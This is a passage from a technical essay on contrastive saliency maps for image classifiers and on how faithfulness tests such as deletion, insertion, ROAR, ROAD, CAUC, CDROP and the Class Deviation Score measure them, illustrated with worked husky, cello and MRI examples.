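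The log odds also stay the same if we add an amount $g$ to every logit, because each log-sum-exp rises by $g$ and the two increases cancel. If we sum the logits instead, the sum for a group of $m$ classes rises by $mg$ and the sum for a group of $n$ classes rises by $ng$. Their difference changes by $(m-n)g$, so it stays the same only if the groups are equal in size.

Suppose again that the snow adds 3 more to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

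| Difference between "dog" and "cat" | Fur | Eyes | Snow before | Snow after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of logits | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Log-sum-exps | 1 | 0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

If the logits are summed, the snow becomes the most important reason for "dog rather than cat" only because the classifier has two dog classes and one cat class. With Wen's 116 dog classes and 52 bird classes, the difference between the sums would change by $64g$.

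Ordinary training mostly prevents a large shift in all 1,000 ImageNet logits, so this failure may be rare. But evidence shared within a group causes a similar problem, and training doesn't remove it, because wheels should raise the logits of all the cars. For "why sports car and not other cars?", Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the other cars' scores from the sports car's score. Suppose the scores are logits and the wheels add 1 to each of the ten car logits. The wheels then score $1 - 9 = -8$, which looks like strong evidence against "sports car", although they have not changed its position relative to any other car. Subtracting the log-sum-exp of the other nine logits instead gives the correct score, $1 - 1 = 0$.

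Dividing each sum of logits by the number of classes would also give 0 for the wheels and remove the effect of a shift in all the logits. But it would still give an ambulance's logit as much weight as a convertible's, even if the classifier gave the ambulance almost no probability. Summing probabilities works better. If the classifier already gives nearly all its probability to cars, raising all the car logits together hardly changes any probability, so the wheels score close to 0.

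### Two stages for a cello and some guitars

Xie and colleagues call their method contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX) because it explains all the leading labels, not just the first. ResNet50's five leading labels for their photograph of instruments ranged from "cello" (0.839) to "electric guitar" (0.008). This example shows why the method needs two stages.

The simpler approach would be to subtract a single map for the other four labels combined from each label's map. For "acoustic guitar", the other four have a total probability of 0.904, 93% of which comes from the cello, so a gradient map of their log-sum-exp is almost entirely a map of the cello. Subtracting it shows that the evidence for "acoustic guitar" is on the left of the picture, but does little to separate the acoustic guitar from the banjo. Xie and colleagues report that the one-stage maps leave the evidence for each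 guitar-like label unclear.

CWOX therefore contrasts the clusters first. If $H_G$ is the map for a cluster and $H_{\text{other}}$ the map for all the other clusters combined, the first stage computes

$$\hat H_G = \max(0,\; H_G - H_{\text{other}}).$$

For the cluster of cello and violin, this marks the right of the picture, and for the acoustic guitar, banjo and electric guitar it marks the left. The second stage compares each label $c$ only with the rest of its own cluster:

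$$\hat H_c = \max(0,\; H_c - H_{G\setminus c}), \quad \text{only where } \hat H_G > 0.$$

The acoustic guitar now competes with the banjo, which has 82% of the weight, and the electric guitar, which has 18%, while the cello no longer has any. The second-stage maps mark the lower body for "acoustic guitar", the bridge for "banjo" and the strings for "electric guitar". In the other group, the bottom of the body supports "cello" and the middle of the strings supports "violin". Xie and colleagues find this plausible because cellos have large bottoms and the middle of their strings looks much like the middle of a violin's.

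The second stage also uses a finer resolution than the first, because it has to find details on the object and not just the object itself. With Grad-CAM, Xie and colleagues use ResNet50's late feature maps for the first stage and finer maps from an earlier layer for the second. With LIME, they use smaller superpixels in the second stage. Some of the extra detail in the second-stage maps may therefore come from the finer resolution rather than the choice of rivals.

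Because CWOX keeps only the places where $\hat H_G$ is positive, it can miss evidence that separates classes within a group. For the husky, the first stage compares the dog cluster with the tabby. The fur scores 1, the eyes score 0.67, and the snow scores −0.10, which is set to 0. In the second stage, the eyes score 1 for the husky. Only the snow favors the malamute over the husky, with a score of 0.3, but the first stage excluded the snow, so the malamute's map is blank.

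CWOX also subtracts finished maps instead of computing one map of the difference between the scores. With plain gradients, the two give the same result before the last step. With Grad-CAM they can differ, as the comparison with Finer-CAM showed, and the log odds then describe CWOX's comparison only approximately.

Xie and colleagues include two mistakes by ResNet50 that show when the clusters help. In the first, the classifier's five labels for an image of a padlock with keys were necklace and whistle (about 0.13 each), magnetic compass (0.11), stopwatch (0.09) and wall clock (0.07). Only the compass and the stopwatch shared a cluster. The map for "wall clock" marked the two keys, which look like the hands of a clock. Part of the ring supported both the compass and the stopwatch. The second stage separated them by marking one area where a compass might have a hanging ring and another where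 a stopwatch might have a button. A developer could learn a good deal from these maps, even though none of the five labels was correct.

In the second mistake, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a gown "hoopskirt" (0.54), ahead of "gown" (0.22), "groom" (0.14) and "lakeside" (0.09). CWOX put "gown" and "groom" in one cluster, perhaps because brides and grooms often appear together, and left "hoopskirt" by itself. The maps marked the large skirt for "hoopskirt", the woman's body for "gown" and the man's face for "groom". But a developer would probably want to know why the classifier chose "hoopskirt" rather than "gown", and no map compares those two labels directly. The first stage contrasts "hoopskirt" with the other three labels together, and the second contrasts "gown" only with "groom". A user who can name the foil would do better to compute the difference between the two logits.

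### Which groups do people have in mind?

Research on how people name things offers some guidance on how broad a group should be. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) argued that people divide concrete objects into categories mainly at one level of abstraction, the basic level. Basic categories carry the most information and differ most from one another. They also have the highest cue validity, meaning roughly that an object's features are good clues to its category. For most people, "dog" is probably a basic category, while "husky" is narrower and "animal" is broader.

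The preferred level depends on what a person knows. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that in their own field, experts used narrower names as often as basic ones and sorted objects into the narrower categories just as fast. A dog breeder may therefore find "why husky?" as natural as "why dog?".

ImageNet's labels are not all equally specific. "Husky" is below the basic level (the name most people would use), so moving up a step can lead to the familiar category "dog". "Screwdriver" is probably already at the basic level, so moving up leads to something broader, like "tool". Requiring a WordNet group to contain at least five classes does not correct for this, because the number of classes depends on how finely ImageNet divides a subject. "Dog" easily qualifies, but an equally familiar category with only four labels would have to merge with its neighbours.

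*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) reports that Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, two models that process both images and text, also prefer basic-level names. Their preferences shift towards narrower names in the way that experts' do. The paper suggests that the models learned this from human data. These findings don't show that an image classifier with 1,000 fixed labels has anything inside it that corresponds to "dog".

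The way people name an object also doesn't determine what they will ask about a classifier. Someone who sees the label "husky" under a photograph can usually tell that the animal is a dog, and may only want to know how the classifier decided on the breed. "Why dog?" is a more natural question if the animal is actually a wolf.

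## What do the standard faithfulness tests measure, and what do they miss?

Researchers usually test saliency maps with removal tests, most of which track the probability of a single class. Those that do are a poor guide to contrastive maps, even if they have no other flaws.

### Deletion and insertion, step by step

Two widely used versions, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the paper that introduced the masking method of the same name. Deletion works as follows:

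1. Rank the pixels from most to least salient.
2. Replace the top-ranked share with a fill, such as plain grey.
3. Run the classifier on the damaged photograph and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat with larger shares until nothing of the photograph is left.
5. Plot the probability against the share removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell early. Here is a coarse, invented example with two maps of the same husky:

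| Share of pixels removed | Husky probability, map A | Husky probability, map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Area under the curve | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Map A does better because the quarter of the photograph it ranks highest contains most of the evidence for "husky". Insertion instead starts from a blurred photograph and restores the sharp pixels, most salient first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

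Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already proposed a test that removes the most relevant regions first. They summarise the curve by the area over it, or AOPC. For one photograph,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals and $f$ is the score of the class. In the example, AOPC is 0.41 for map A and 0.28 for map B. AOPC is simply the starting probability minus the average height of the curve. If both tests use the same steps and fill and remove the whole photograph, they must therefore rank the maps in the same order.

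Settings differ between studies. Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, repeated this ten times to even out the randomness, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), other studies stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Stopping early tests only whether the map identifies the most important regions, while the full curve also depends on how the map orders the rest. Gomez and Mouchère describe a version that divides each curve by its highest value, which keeps photographs with confident predictions from dominating the average.

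All these areas depend only on the order of the pixels. A map that scores the eyes a hundred times higher than the fur gets the same result as one that scores the eyes slightly higher. Gomez and Mouchère describe an alternative, deletion correlation, which hides the regions one after another and correlates each region's saliency with the change in the class score. Another metric, average drop, takes only one step. It multiplies the photograph by the map, which darkens the less salient parts, and measures how far the class score falls. A smaller fall is better. Gomez and Mouchère compared several of these metrics on 100 test images and found only limited agreement.

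Even deletion and insertion favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion scores improved when maps became sharper. Insertion favours more spread-out maps because they also restore useful secondary information. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it.

### Missing evidence or a strange photograph?

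A photograph with grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data. If the husky probability falls, the cause may be the missing eyes or the holes themselves. Similarly, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might mistake an oval region uncovered on a plain background for a balloon. They start insertion from a blurred photograph to reduce this problem. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and they want to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. This reason is questionable, because if the grey patch itself fools the classifier, we learn little about the map from a steep curve.

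Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the problem can be. Their network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost can be attributed to missing information, and the rest came from testing the network on a kind of picture it had not been trained on.

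Their remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, fills the holes with the average colour and trains a new network. The further the new network's accuracy falls, the better the map. They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone.

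Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

However, ROAR tests a different classifier from the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR reveals more about the key features of the dataset than about the particular model. For example, a faithful map for the horse classifier that relied on a watermark would mark the watermark, but a network retrained without watermarks could learn to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy would then hardly fall, and the faithful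 map would get a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a second problem, which is that the shape of the hole can give away the class. In their example, a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR removes it. The retrained network can then read the answer from the position of the hole. They separate the two sources of information with the identity

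$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x'),$$

where $C$ is the class, $M$ the shape of the hole, $x'$ the filled photograph, and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The left side determines the test result. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal, which is what the test should measure. The second term is what the shape reveals by itself. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if the fill makes the exact shape obvious, as a colour reserved for removed pixels would.

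The Remove and Debias (ROAD) test estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds noise, which makes the outline of the removed area harder to detect. With ROAD, the ranking of saliency methods depended much less on whether the most or the least salient pixels were removed first. Retraining the model also no longer made a significant difference, so ROAD omits it, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

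Blurring a saliency map can improve its result on both tests, even though blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the classifier. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring maps before testing improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Some of the differences were small, and the effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, was inconclusive.

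The likely reason is that one large hole destroys more of an object than many scattered ones of the same total area. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds and retrained the network, it reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when they removed a random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice of pixels depended on the classifier. This may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

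### How much difference does the fill make?

Poolpol and colleagues tested the effect of the fill directly in their breast MRI study, published in September 2026. They had 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and used 792 to train a vision transformer and 116 to test it. They removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four fills. Two were black and white values outside the range found in the test scans, and a third was the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged but stops the transformer from using the removed patches.

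The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Grad-SAM weights a transformer's attention by class gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that applies the gradients at each position instead of averaging them.

| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
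| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method is much better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. All five areas are close to one third, as we would expect if a few black patches were enough to make the model give its three classes roughly equal probability. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats the random ranking by 0.176.

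In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the fill mainly changes how far the methods are from random, which matters a great deal when judging whether a map is any good at all. They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill, but gradient rollout and Grad-CAM lead in every column. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap each time, so the changes in first place may be chance. Grad-SAM also stays ahead of HiResCAM throughout.

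The result also depended on whether the test used deletion or insertion. With attention masking, Grad-SAM was clearly better than random on deletion (0.412 against 0.512, lower is better). On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-SAM scored 0.525 and random scored 0.505, but their intervals overlapped.

A fill can also make some evidence impossible to remove. Samek and colleagues discuss a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 partly because strokes are missing on the left. Random colours would destroy this gap, but a black fill changes nothing if the digit is white on black, so a map that correctly marks the gap gets no credit for it.

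Poolpol and colleagues name two more choices that can affect the results, although they did not vary them. One is the size of the removed pieces. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can shift a classifier's score sharply even when the image barely changes. Removing scattered pixels also leaves neighbouring pixels that show what was there.

The other is whether the curve tracks the predicted class or the true one. The MRI model was right on 57% of the test scans, so this choice changes the tracked class for the other 43%. For the husky that a classifier mistook for a wolf because of the snow, hiding the snow should lower the probability of "wolf" and may raise that of "husky". A map that highlights the snow would then do well on the "wolf" curve and badly on the "husky" curve.

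### Overlap with a tumour is not reliance on it

Localisation scores compare the map with a region that people have marked, so they don't require running the classifier on altered images. The Pointing Game counts how often the most salient point lies inside the region, and relevance mass is the share of total saliency inside it. A faithful map of the horse classifier would score badly on both, because the classifier relies on the watermark, which lies outside the horse. Gomez and Mouchère point out that such scores therefore measure the model as well as the map.

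In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (October 2026) show how far the two kinds of score can diverge. They used 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained one set of networks normally to distinguish three types of tumour, and a second set with an extra objective that encouraged the Grad-CAM map to move with the image when the image was cropped or flipped.

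| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | Higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass | Higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (removes superpixels) | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps overlapped more with the tumours, but the three removal tests gave conflicting results on whether the maps had become more faithful. The changes in insertion and deletion scores were no larger than the variation between the five splits of the patients.

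Both sets of networks classified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94% of the time, but the most salient point lay inside the tumour in only 7% of images for the networks with ordinary training and 13% for those trained with the extra objective. These maps may still be faithful, because earlier research on the same images showed that a classifier can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour.

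Akter and colleagues tested one dataset, one architecture, one saliency method and one random seed. The extra objective also changed the classifiers, so a difference in the deletion area may come from the classifier rather than the map. So the study shows only that better overlap is not enough to conclude that the maps became more faithful, not that the extra objective made them less faithful.

### Two maps with the same deletion score

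Even with a perfect fill and the right patch size, deletion can give the same score to maps that answer different questions. Take a photograph of a husky with the same probabilities as in the earlier three-feature example. Suppose that one map marks the dog's whole head and another marks only the details that distinguish a husky from a malamute. We hide the regions that each map ranks highest:

| Photograph | Husky | Malamute | Tabby | Both dogs together |
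|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Without the head | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Without the husky details | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The husky probability falls from 0.60 to 0.20 in both cases. If the two curves also match at every other step, the maps have the same deletion score and AOPC.

But the first removal took away the evidence for a dog, while the second took away only the details that mark it as a husky. Without the head, the classifier still prefers husky to malamute by two to one, so the first map is a good answer to "why dog?" but not to "why husky rather than malamute?". Removing the husky details changes the odds from two to one in favour of the husky to seven to two against it but leaves the probability of a dog at 0.90, so the second map answers the question about the malamute but not the one about dogs.

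The equal scores are correct for someone who asks only "why husky?", because the husky probability depends on both regions. But it is a mistake to use deletion to choose between maps that are meant to answer the other questions. In 2015, Samek and colleagues observed that a map covering the whole of a handwritten 3 is not useful for explaining the classification, because it doesn't show what distinguishes a 3 from an 8 or a 9. But their test tracks the score of one class, so a map that highlights the whole digit can still score well.

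A test that tracks a softmax probability also involves some contrast. In both rows of the example, the combined probability of the husky's rivals rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The deletion curve shows this total but not which rival gained. The curve can also fall when the husky logit is unchanged, if hiding a region raises a rival's logit.

Tracking the husky logit would remove the comparison, but then adding the same amount to every logit would again change the curve without changing any prediction. For a question about two breeds, the test has to record what happens to both, as contrastive metrics do.

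### Do ten metrics help more than one?

A researcher who distrusts deletion might run several metrics to see whether they agree. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that many faithfulness metrics have the same ideal map. The paper writes ten metrics in a common notation, including deletion, insertion, IROF and a version of AOPC. Four correlate saliency with the effect of removal, and the other six use only the order of the pixels.

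The argument starts from a map whose scores, added up over any set of patches, correlate as well as possible with the effect of removing that set. Such a map is optimal for the four correlation metrics by construction. It must also satisfy this rule: if one set of patches has a total score at least as high as another's, removing it must have at least as large an effect. When we remove patches in order of saliency, the set removed at each step has the highest total score possible for its size, so removing it also has the largest effect possible for its size. The probability therefore falls as fast as possible at every step, which makes the map optimal for deletion and the other ordering metrics as well.

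Guo and colleagues assume that such a map exists, but for some classifiers it can't. Suppose a classifier needs only one eye and one ear to recognise a husky. Hiding both eyes lowers the probability, and so does hiding both ears, but hiding the left eye and left ear has no effect. By the rule, the two eyes must have a higher total than the left eye and left ear, so the right eye must score higher than the left ear. Hiding the right eye and right ear has no effect either, so the two ears must have a higher total than that pair. The left ear must then score higher than the right eye, which contradicts the first result.

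The result also requires every metric to measure the effect of removal in the same way and for the same output. Even then, metrics that agree on the best map may rank imperfect maps differently. Guo and colleagues themselves show two metrics giving conflicting results for the same explanations.

Their result also shows why agreement between the ten metrics would not answer a contrastive question. All ten use a single number from the classifier, such as the husky probability. If removing the head lowers that number in the same way as removing the husky details, adding more metrics of this kind won't show which classes gained the probability. Replacing the husky probability with the difference between the husky and malamute logits would change the question, and therefore the ideal map.

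### How researchers use these tests now

*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, October 2026) is a good example of current practice. It compares two vision transformers that classify photographs of 200 bird species. One first learned to classify the birds, and the other to write captions for them. Both then received the same classification training and reached similar accuracy, about 86% and 85%.

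They masked patches with the median colour of the training images, which they expected to look less unnatural than black, and tracked the probability of the true species. They removed the most salient patches first in one test and the least salient first in the other. In the second test, a large area is good, because removing unimportant patches should change little. They also measured how much saliency fell on the background. For maps that combine attention with gradients, the results were:

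| Measure | Better if | Classification first | Captions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, most salient removed first | Lower | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| Area, least salient removed first | Higher | 0.772 | 0.705 |
| Share of saliency on the background | Lower | 0.685 | 0.614 |

Kibria and Lafond interpret the lower area in the first row as a sign that the caption-trained model depends more on the regions its maps mark, consistent with more faithful explanations. But the same model also lost confidence faster when they removed the least salient patches, so a simpler explanation is that masking of any kind disturbs it more. The gap between the two areas is less sensitive to this effect. It is 0.572 for the caption-trained model and 0.595 for the model that learned to classify first, which slightly favours the latter. The same is true for their second type of map.

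With 200 bird species, it also matters a lot which classes gain the probability that the true species loses. Masking a beak might make the classifier choose a closely related species, or it might leave a picture that no longer looks much like a bird. Kibria and Lafond tracked only the probability of the true species, so their curves would look the same in either case.

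## How were contrastive maps scored before?

In the previous section's husky example, deletion could not separate a map of the dog's head from a map of the details that distinguish a husky, although only hiding the details raised the malamute's probability. Xie and colleagues proposed a score that registers both the target's loss and the rival's gain. For a target class $A$ and a rival $B$, which can also be a set of classes, the contrastive score is

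$$s = P(A)\,(1-P(B)).$$

It falls when the target loses probability or the rival gains it. In the example, it drops from 0.42 to 0.18 without the head and to 0.06 without the husky details, so the second map now does better.

### CAUC and CDROP

Xie and colleagues built two metrics on this score. Both remove pixels in order of saliency, as deletion does, but they stop early. A pixel counts as salient only if its value is at least half the highest value in the map. Contrastive AUC (CAUC) adds up the contrastive score while the salient pixels disappear:

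$$\text{CAUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{m}s(r),$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels in the photograph, $m$ the number of salient ones, and $s(r)$ the score after the first $r-1$ pixels have gone. Lower is better. Maps differ in how many salient pixels they have, so a comparison uses the smallest $m$ among them. This ignores some of the salient pixels in the larger maps, so the second metric, CDROP, uses all of them:

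$$\text{CDROP} = \frac{s(1)-s(m+1)}{\log_2\!\left(1+\max(m,\tau)/\tau\right)}, \qquad \tau = 0.05\,n.$$

Higher values are better here. The numerator is the total drop in the contrastive score. The denominator is 1 for maps with up to 5% salient pixels and grows slowly beyond that, because Xie and colleagues think too many salient pixels distract the user.

Their example is the photograph of a cello and some guitars, for which the contrastive score for "cello" against "violin" starts at 0.82. They compared three maps for "cello": the two-stage map, a one-stage map that subtracts all the other leading labels together, and an ordinary single-class map. The last column follows from the CDROP formula for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

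| Map for "cello" | Salient pixels | CAUC | CDROP | Score after removing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 2,377 | 0.023 | 0.505 | 0.32 |
| One-stage | 7,686 | 0.033 | 0.364 | 0.09 |
| Single-class | 12,402 | 0.033 | 0.309 | 0.03 |

The CAUC values are small because the formula divides by the total number of pixels in the photograph. Over the first 2,377 pixels removed, about 5% of the photograph, the contrastive score averages 0.49 for the two-stage map and 0.70 for the single-class map. This difference is clear, and the same number of pixels is removed for both maps.

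The CDROP result is harder to interpret. The single-class map produces the largest total drop, 0.79, but it marks a quarter of the photograph, so the formula divides the drop by 2.57. Penalizing large maps is reasonable if we want maps that people can take in quickly, but that is a judgement about readers, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it doesn't belong in a measure of faithfulness.

### The results on 10,000 photographs

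Xie and colleagues then tested four methods of making maps on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to five leading labels for each. The fourth method, from earlier work, multiplies the target's map by the inverse of its rivals' map instead of subtracting. CAUC is reported in thousandths and CDROP in hundredths.

| Metric | Network and base method | Single-class | One-stage, subtracting | One-stage, multiplying | Two-stage |
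|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAUC (lower is better) | ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 7.54 | 7.19 | 7.68 | 5.78 |
| | ResNet50, RISE | 5.18 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.08 |
| | GoogleNet, Grad-CAM | 5.93 | 5.37 | 6.12 | 4.47 |
| | GoogleNet, RISE | 3.36 | 3.12 | 3.24 | 2.78 |
| CDROP (higher is better) | ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 6.84 | 7.01 | 5.22 | 8.21 |
| | ResNet50, RISE | 8.19 | 8.35 | 7.01 | 8.97 |
| | GoogleNet, Grad-CAM | 6.56 | 6.59 | 5.05 | 7.64 |
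| | GoogleNet, RISE | 7.68 | 7.73 | 6.32 | 8.32 |

The two-stage maps have the best scores in every row. Their CAUC is 17% to 25% lower than that of the single-class maps, and their CDROP is 8% to 20% higher. However, the test compares each label with the rest of its own confusion cluster, which is the same comparison that the second stage makes. The one-stage maps compare the label with all the other leading labels, which is somewhat different from what the test measures. The finer resolution of the second stage may also improve the two-stage scores.

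The two metrics can rank methods differently. With RISE, the multiplying method does better than the single-class maps on CAUC but worse on CDROP, for both networks.

### What the students learned to do

Xie and colleagues also ran the matching experiment with 120 students, and the two-stage maps did far better than the alternatives. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification (Supplementary Material)* describes the procedure. Ten AI researchers nominated and voted on ten pairs of labels that ResNet50 tends to confuse, such as cello and violin, harvester and tractor, and basketball and volleyball. Each student worked through two pairs. For each pair, the student practised by guessing which map belonged to which label and seeing the answer, then matched maps to labels for new photographs.

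For the two-stage maps, the 95% confidence intervals around the students' accuracy are about 9 percentage points either way for the experienced group and 12 for the inexperienced group. They do not overlap with the intervals for the multiplying method, which was the earlier contrastive method in that experiment. Students also rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

| Group | Single-class | One-stage, multiplying | Two-stage |
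|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Inexperienced | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The experiment does not show that the second stage helped, because the students may have benefited from subtraction alone. Xie and colleagues left out the one-stage subtracting method, partly because it gives the same maps as the two-stage method when all the leading labels belong to one cluster.

It also doesn't show that the maps are faithful. Suppose a method always marked the top of the picture for "cello" and the bottom for "violin", whatever the classifier did. The students would learn the rule during practice and then match every new map correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks has the same problem.

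### Two different maps can both be wrong

Some researchers use "contrastivity" to mean only that a method gives different maps for different classes. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class with the map for another class picked at random. They use structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look, and treat lower similarity as better contrastivity.

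This calculation doesn't measure how the classifier responds when the marked pixels are removed, so it has the same weaknesses as the overlap test by Williamson and colleagues. Maps of two opposite corners would score very well even if the classifier ignored both corners, and faithful logit maps of two breeds can score badly because both should mark the fur. Another weakness is that the second class is chosen at random. For a photograph of a husky, it will usually be unrelated, and a method that separates a husky from a teapot may still fail to separate it from a malamute.

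Arrighi and colleagues treat contrastivity and faithfulness as separate properties, and they found that a good score on one can come with a poor score on the other. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of supervised contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent images of the same class similarly and images of different classes differently. (Here "contrastive" describes the training and is unrelated to contrastive questions.) On photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, one of these kinds had the best result on a deletion test, 0.10 compared with 0.17 for ordinary training, where lower is better. But its maps for different classes were also the most alike, with a similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.20. The deletion result may be partly due to the network rather than its maps, because Arrighi and colleagues suggest that networks trained this way cope better with damaged images.

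### The Class Deviation Score

The third earlier metric, the Class Deviation Score (CDS), comes from work on contrastive questions but was not designed to score saliency maps. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (2023), separate three causal questions:

- Why is this image a P?
- Why is this image a P rather than a Q? (P-contrast)
- Why is this image a P while that one is a Q? (O-contrast)

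The RFxG taxonomy has no category for the third question, because it involves two images. Wang and colleagues ask it about adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. In one of their examples, the classifier labels an altered photograph of an ostrich "bustard".

Counterfactual Contrastive Explanation (CCE) makes slightly altered copies of the photograph and marks where the network's late features change. For "why P?", the alteration lowers the logit of P and leaves the other logits unchanged. For "why P rather than Q?", it also raises the logit of Q. CCE splits the O-contrast question into two P-contrast questions, one for each image.

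CDS scores the altered copy $x_c$ against the original $x_0$:

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{Z_p(x_0)-Z_p(x_c)}{1+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(Z_{\neg p}(x_0),\,Z_{\neg p}(x_c)\big)\big]},$$

where $Z_p$ is the target's logit, $Z_{\neg p}$ stands for the outputs for all the other classes, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A high score means that the alteration lowered the target and left the other classes in much the same proportions. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, CCE scored 5.96, an earlier masking method 4.43 and random noise 1.14. CCE's lead is unsurprising, because its alteration for "why P?" optimises almost the same thing as CDS.

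Wang and colleagues scored their contrastive maps with insertion and deletion, which are not contrastive metrics. On ResNet-50, the gap between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves was 40.06 for CCE and 39.95 for the next best method. Wang and colleagues also asked 100 students to rate how well three kinds of map convinced them of the model's result. CCE averaged 4.34 out of 5, Grad-CAM 4.02 and a third method 2.93. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, and an unfaithful map could also be convincing.

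### Do the RFxG criticisms hold?

Elisha and colleagues criticise all three metrics. They object that CDS measures the effect on the target class but not the effect on a particular foil. The three-feature classifier, with logits of 3 for the husky, 2.3 for the malamute and 1.2 for the tabby, shows that they are right. Hiding the eyes lowers only the husky logit, by 1, so CDS is 1. Hiding the fur lowers the husky and malamute logits by 2 and the tabby's by 1, so CDS is about 1.8 if we convert the two rivals' logits into probabilities before comparing them. CDS therefore scores the fur higher, although hiding the fur leaves the husky's lead over the malamute unchanged and hiding the eyes reverses it. A feature that only counted against the malamute would get a CDS of 0, even though it would be a good answer to "why husky rather than malamute?".

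Elisha and colleagues' second objection is to the threshold in CAUC. Xie and colleagues introduced it partly because their maps contain many zeros, which can't be meaningfully ranked. Elisha and colleagues point out that many maps for transformers have few zeros, so the test may remove only a small part of what the map marks.

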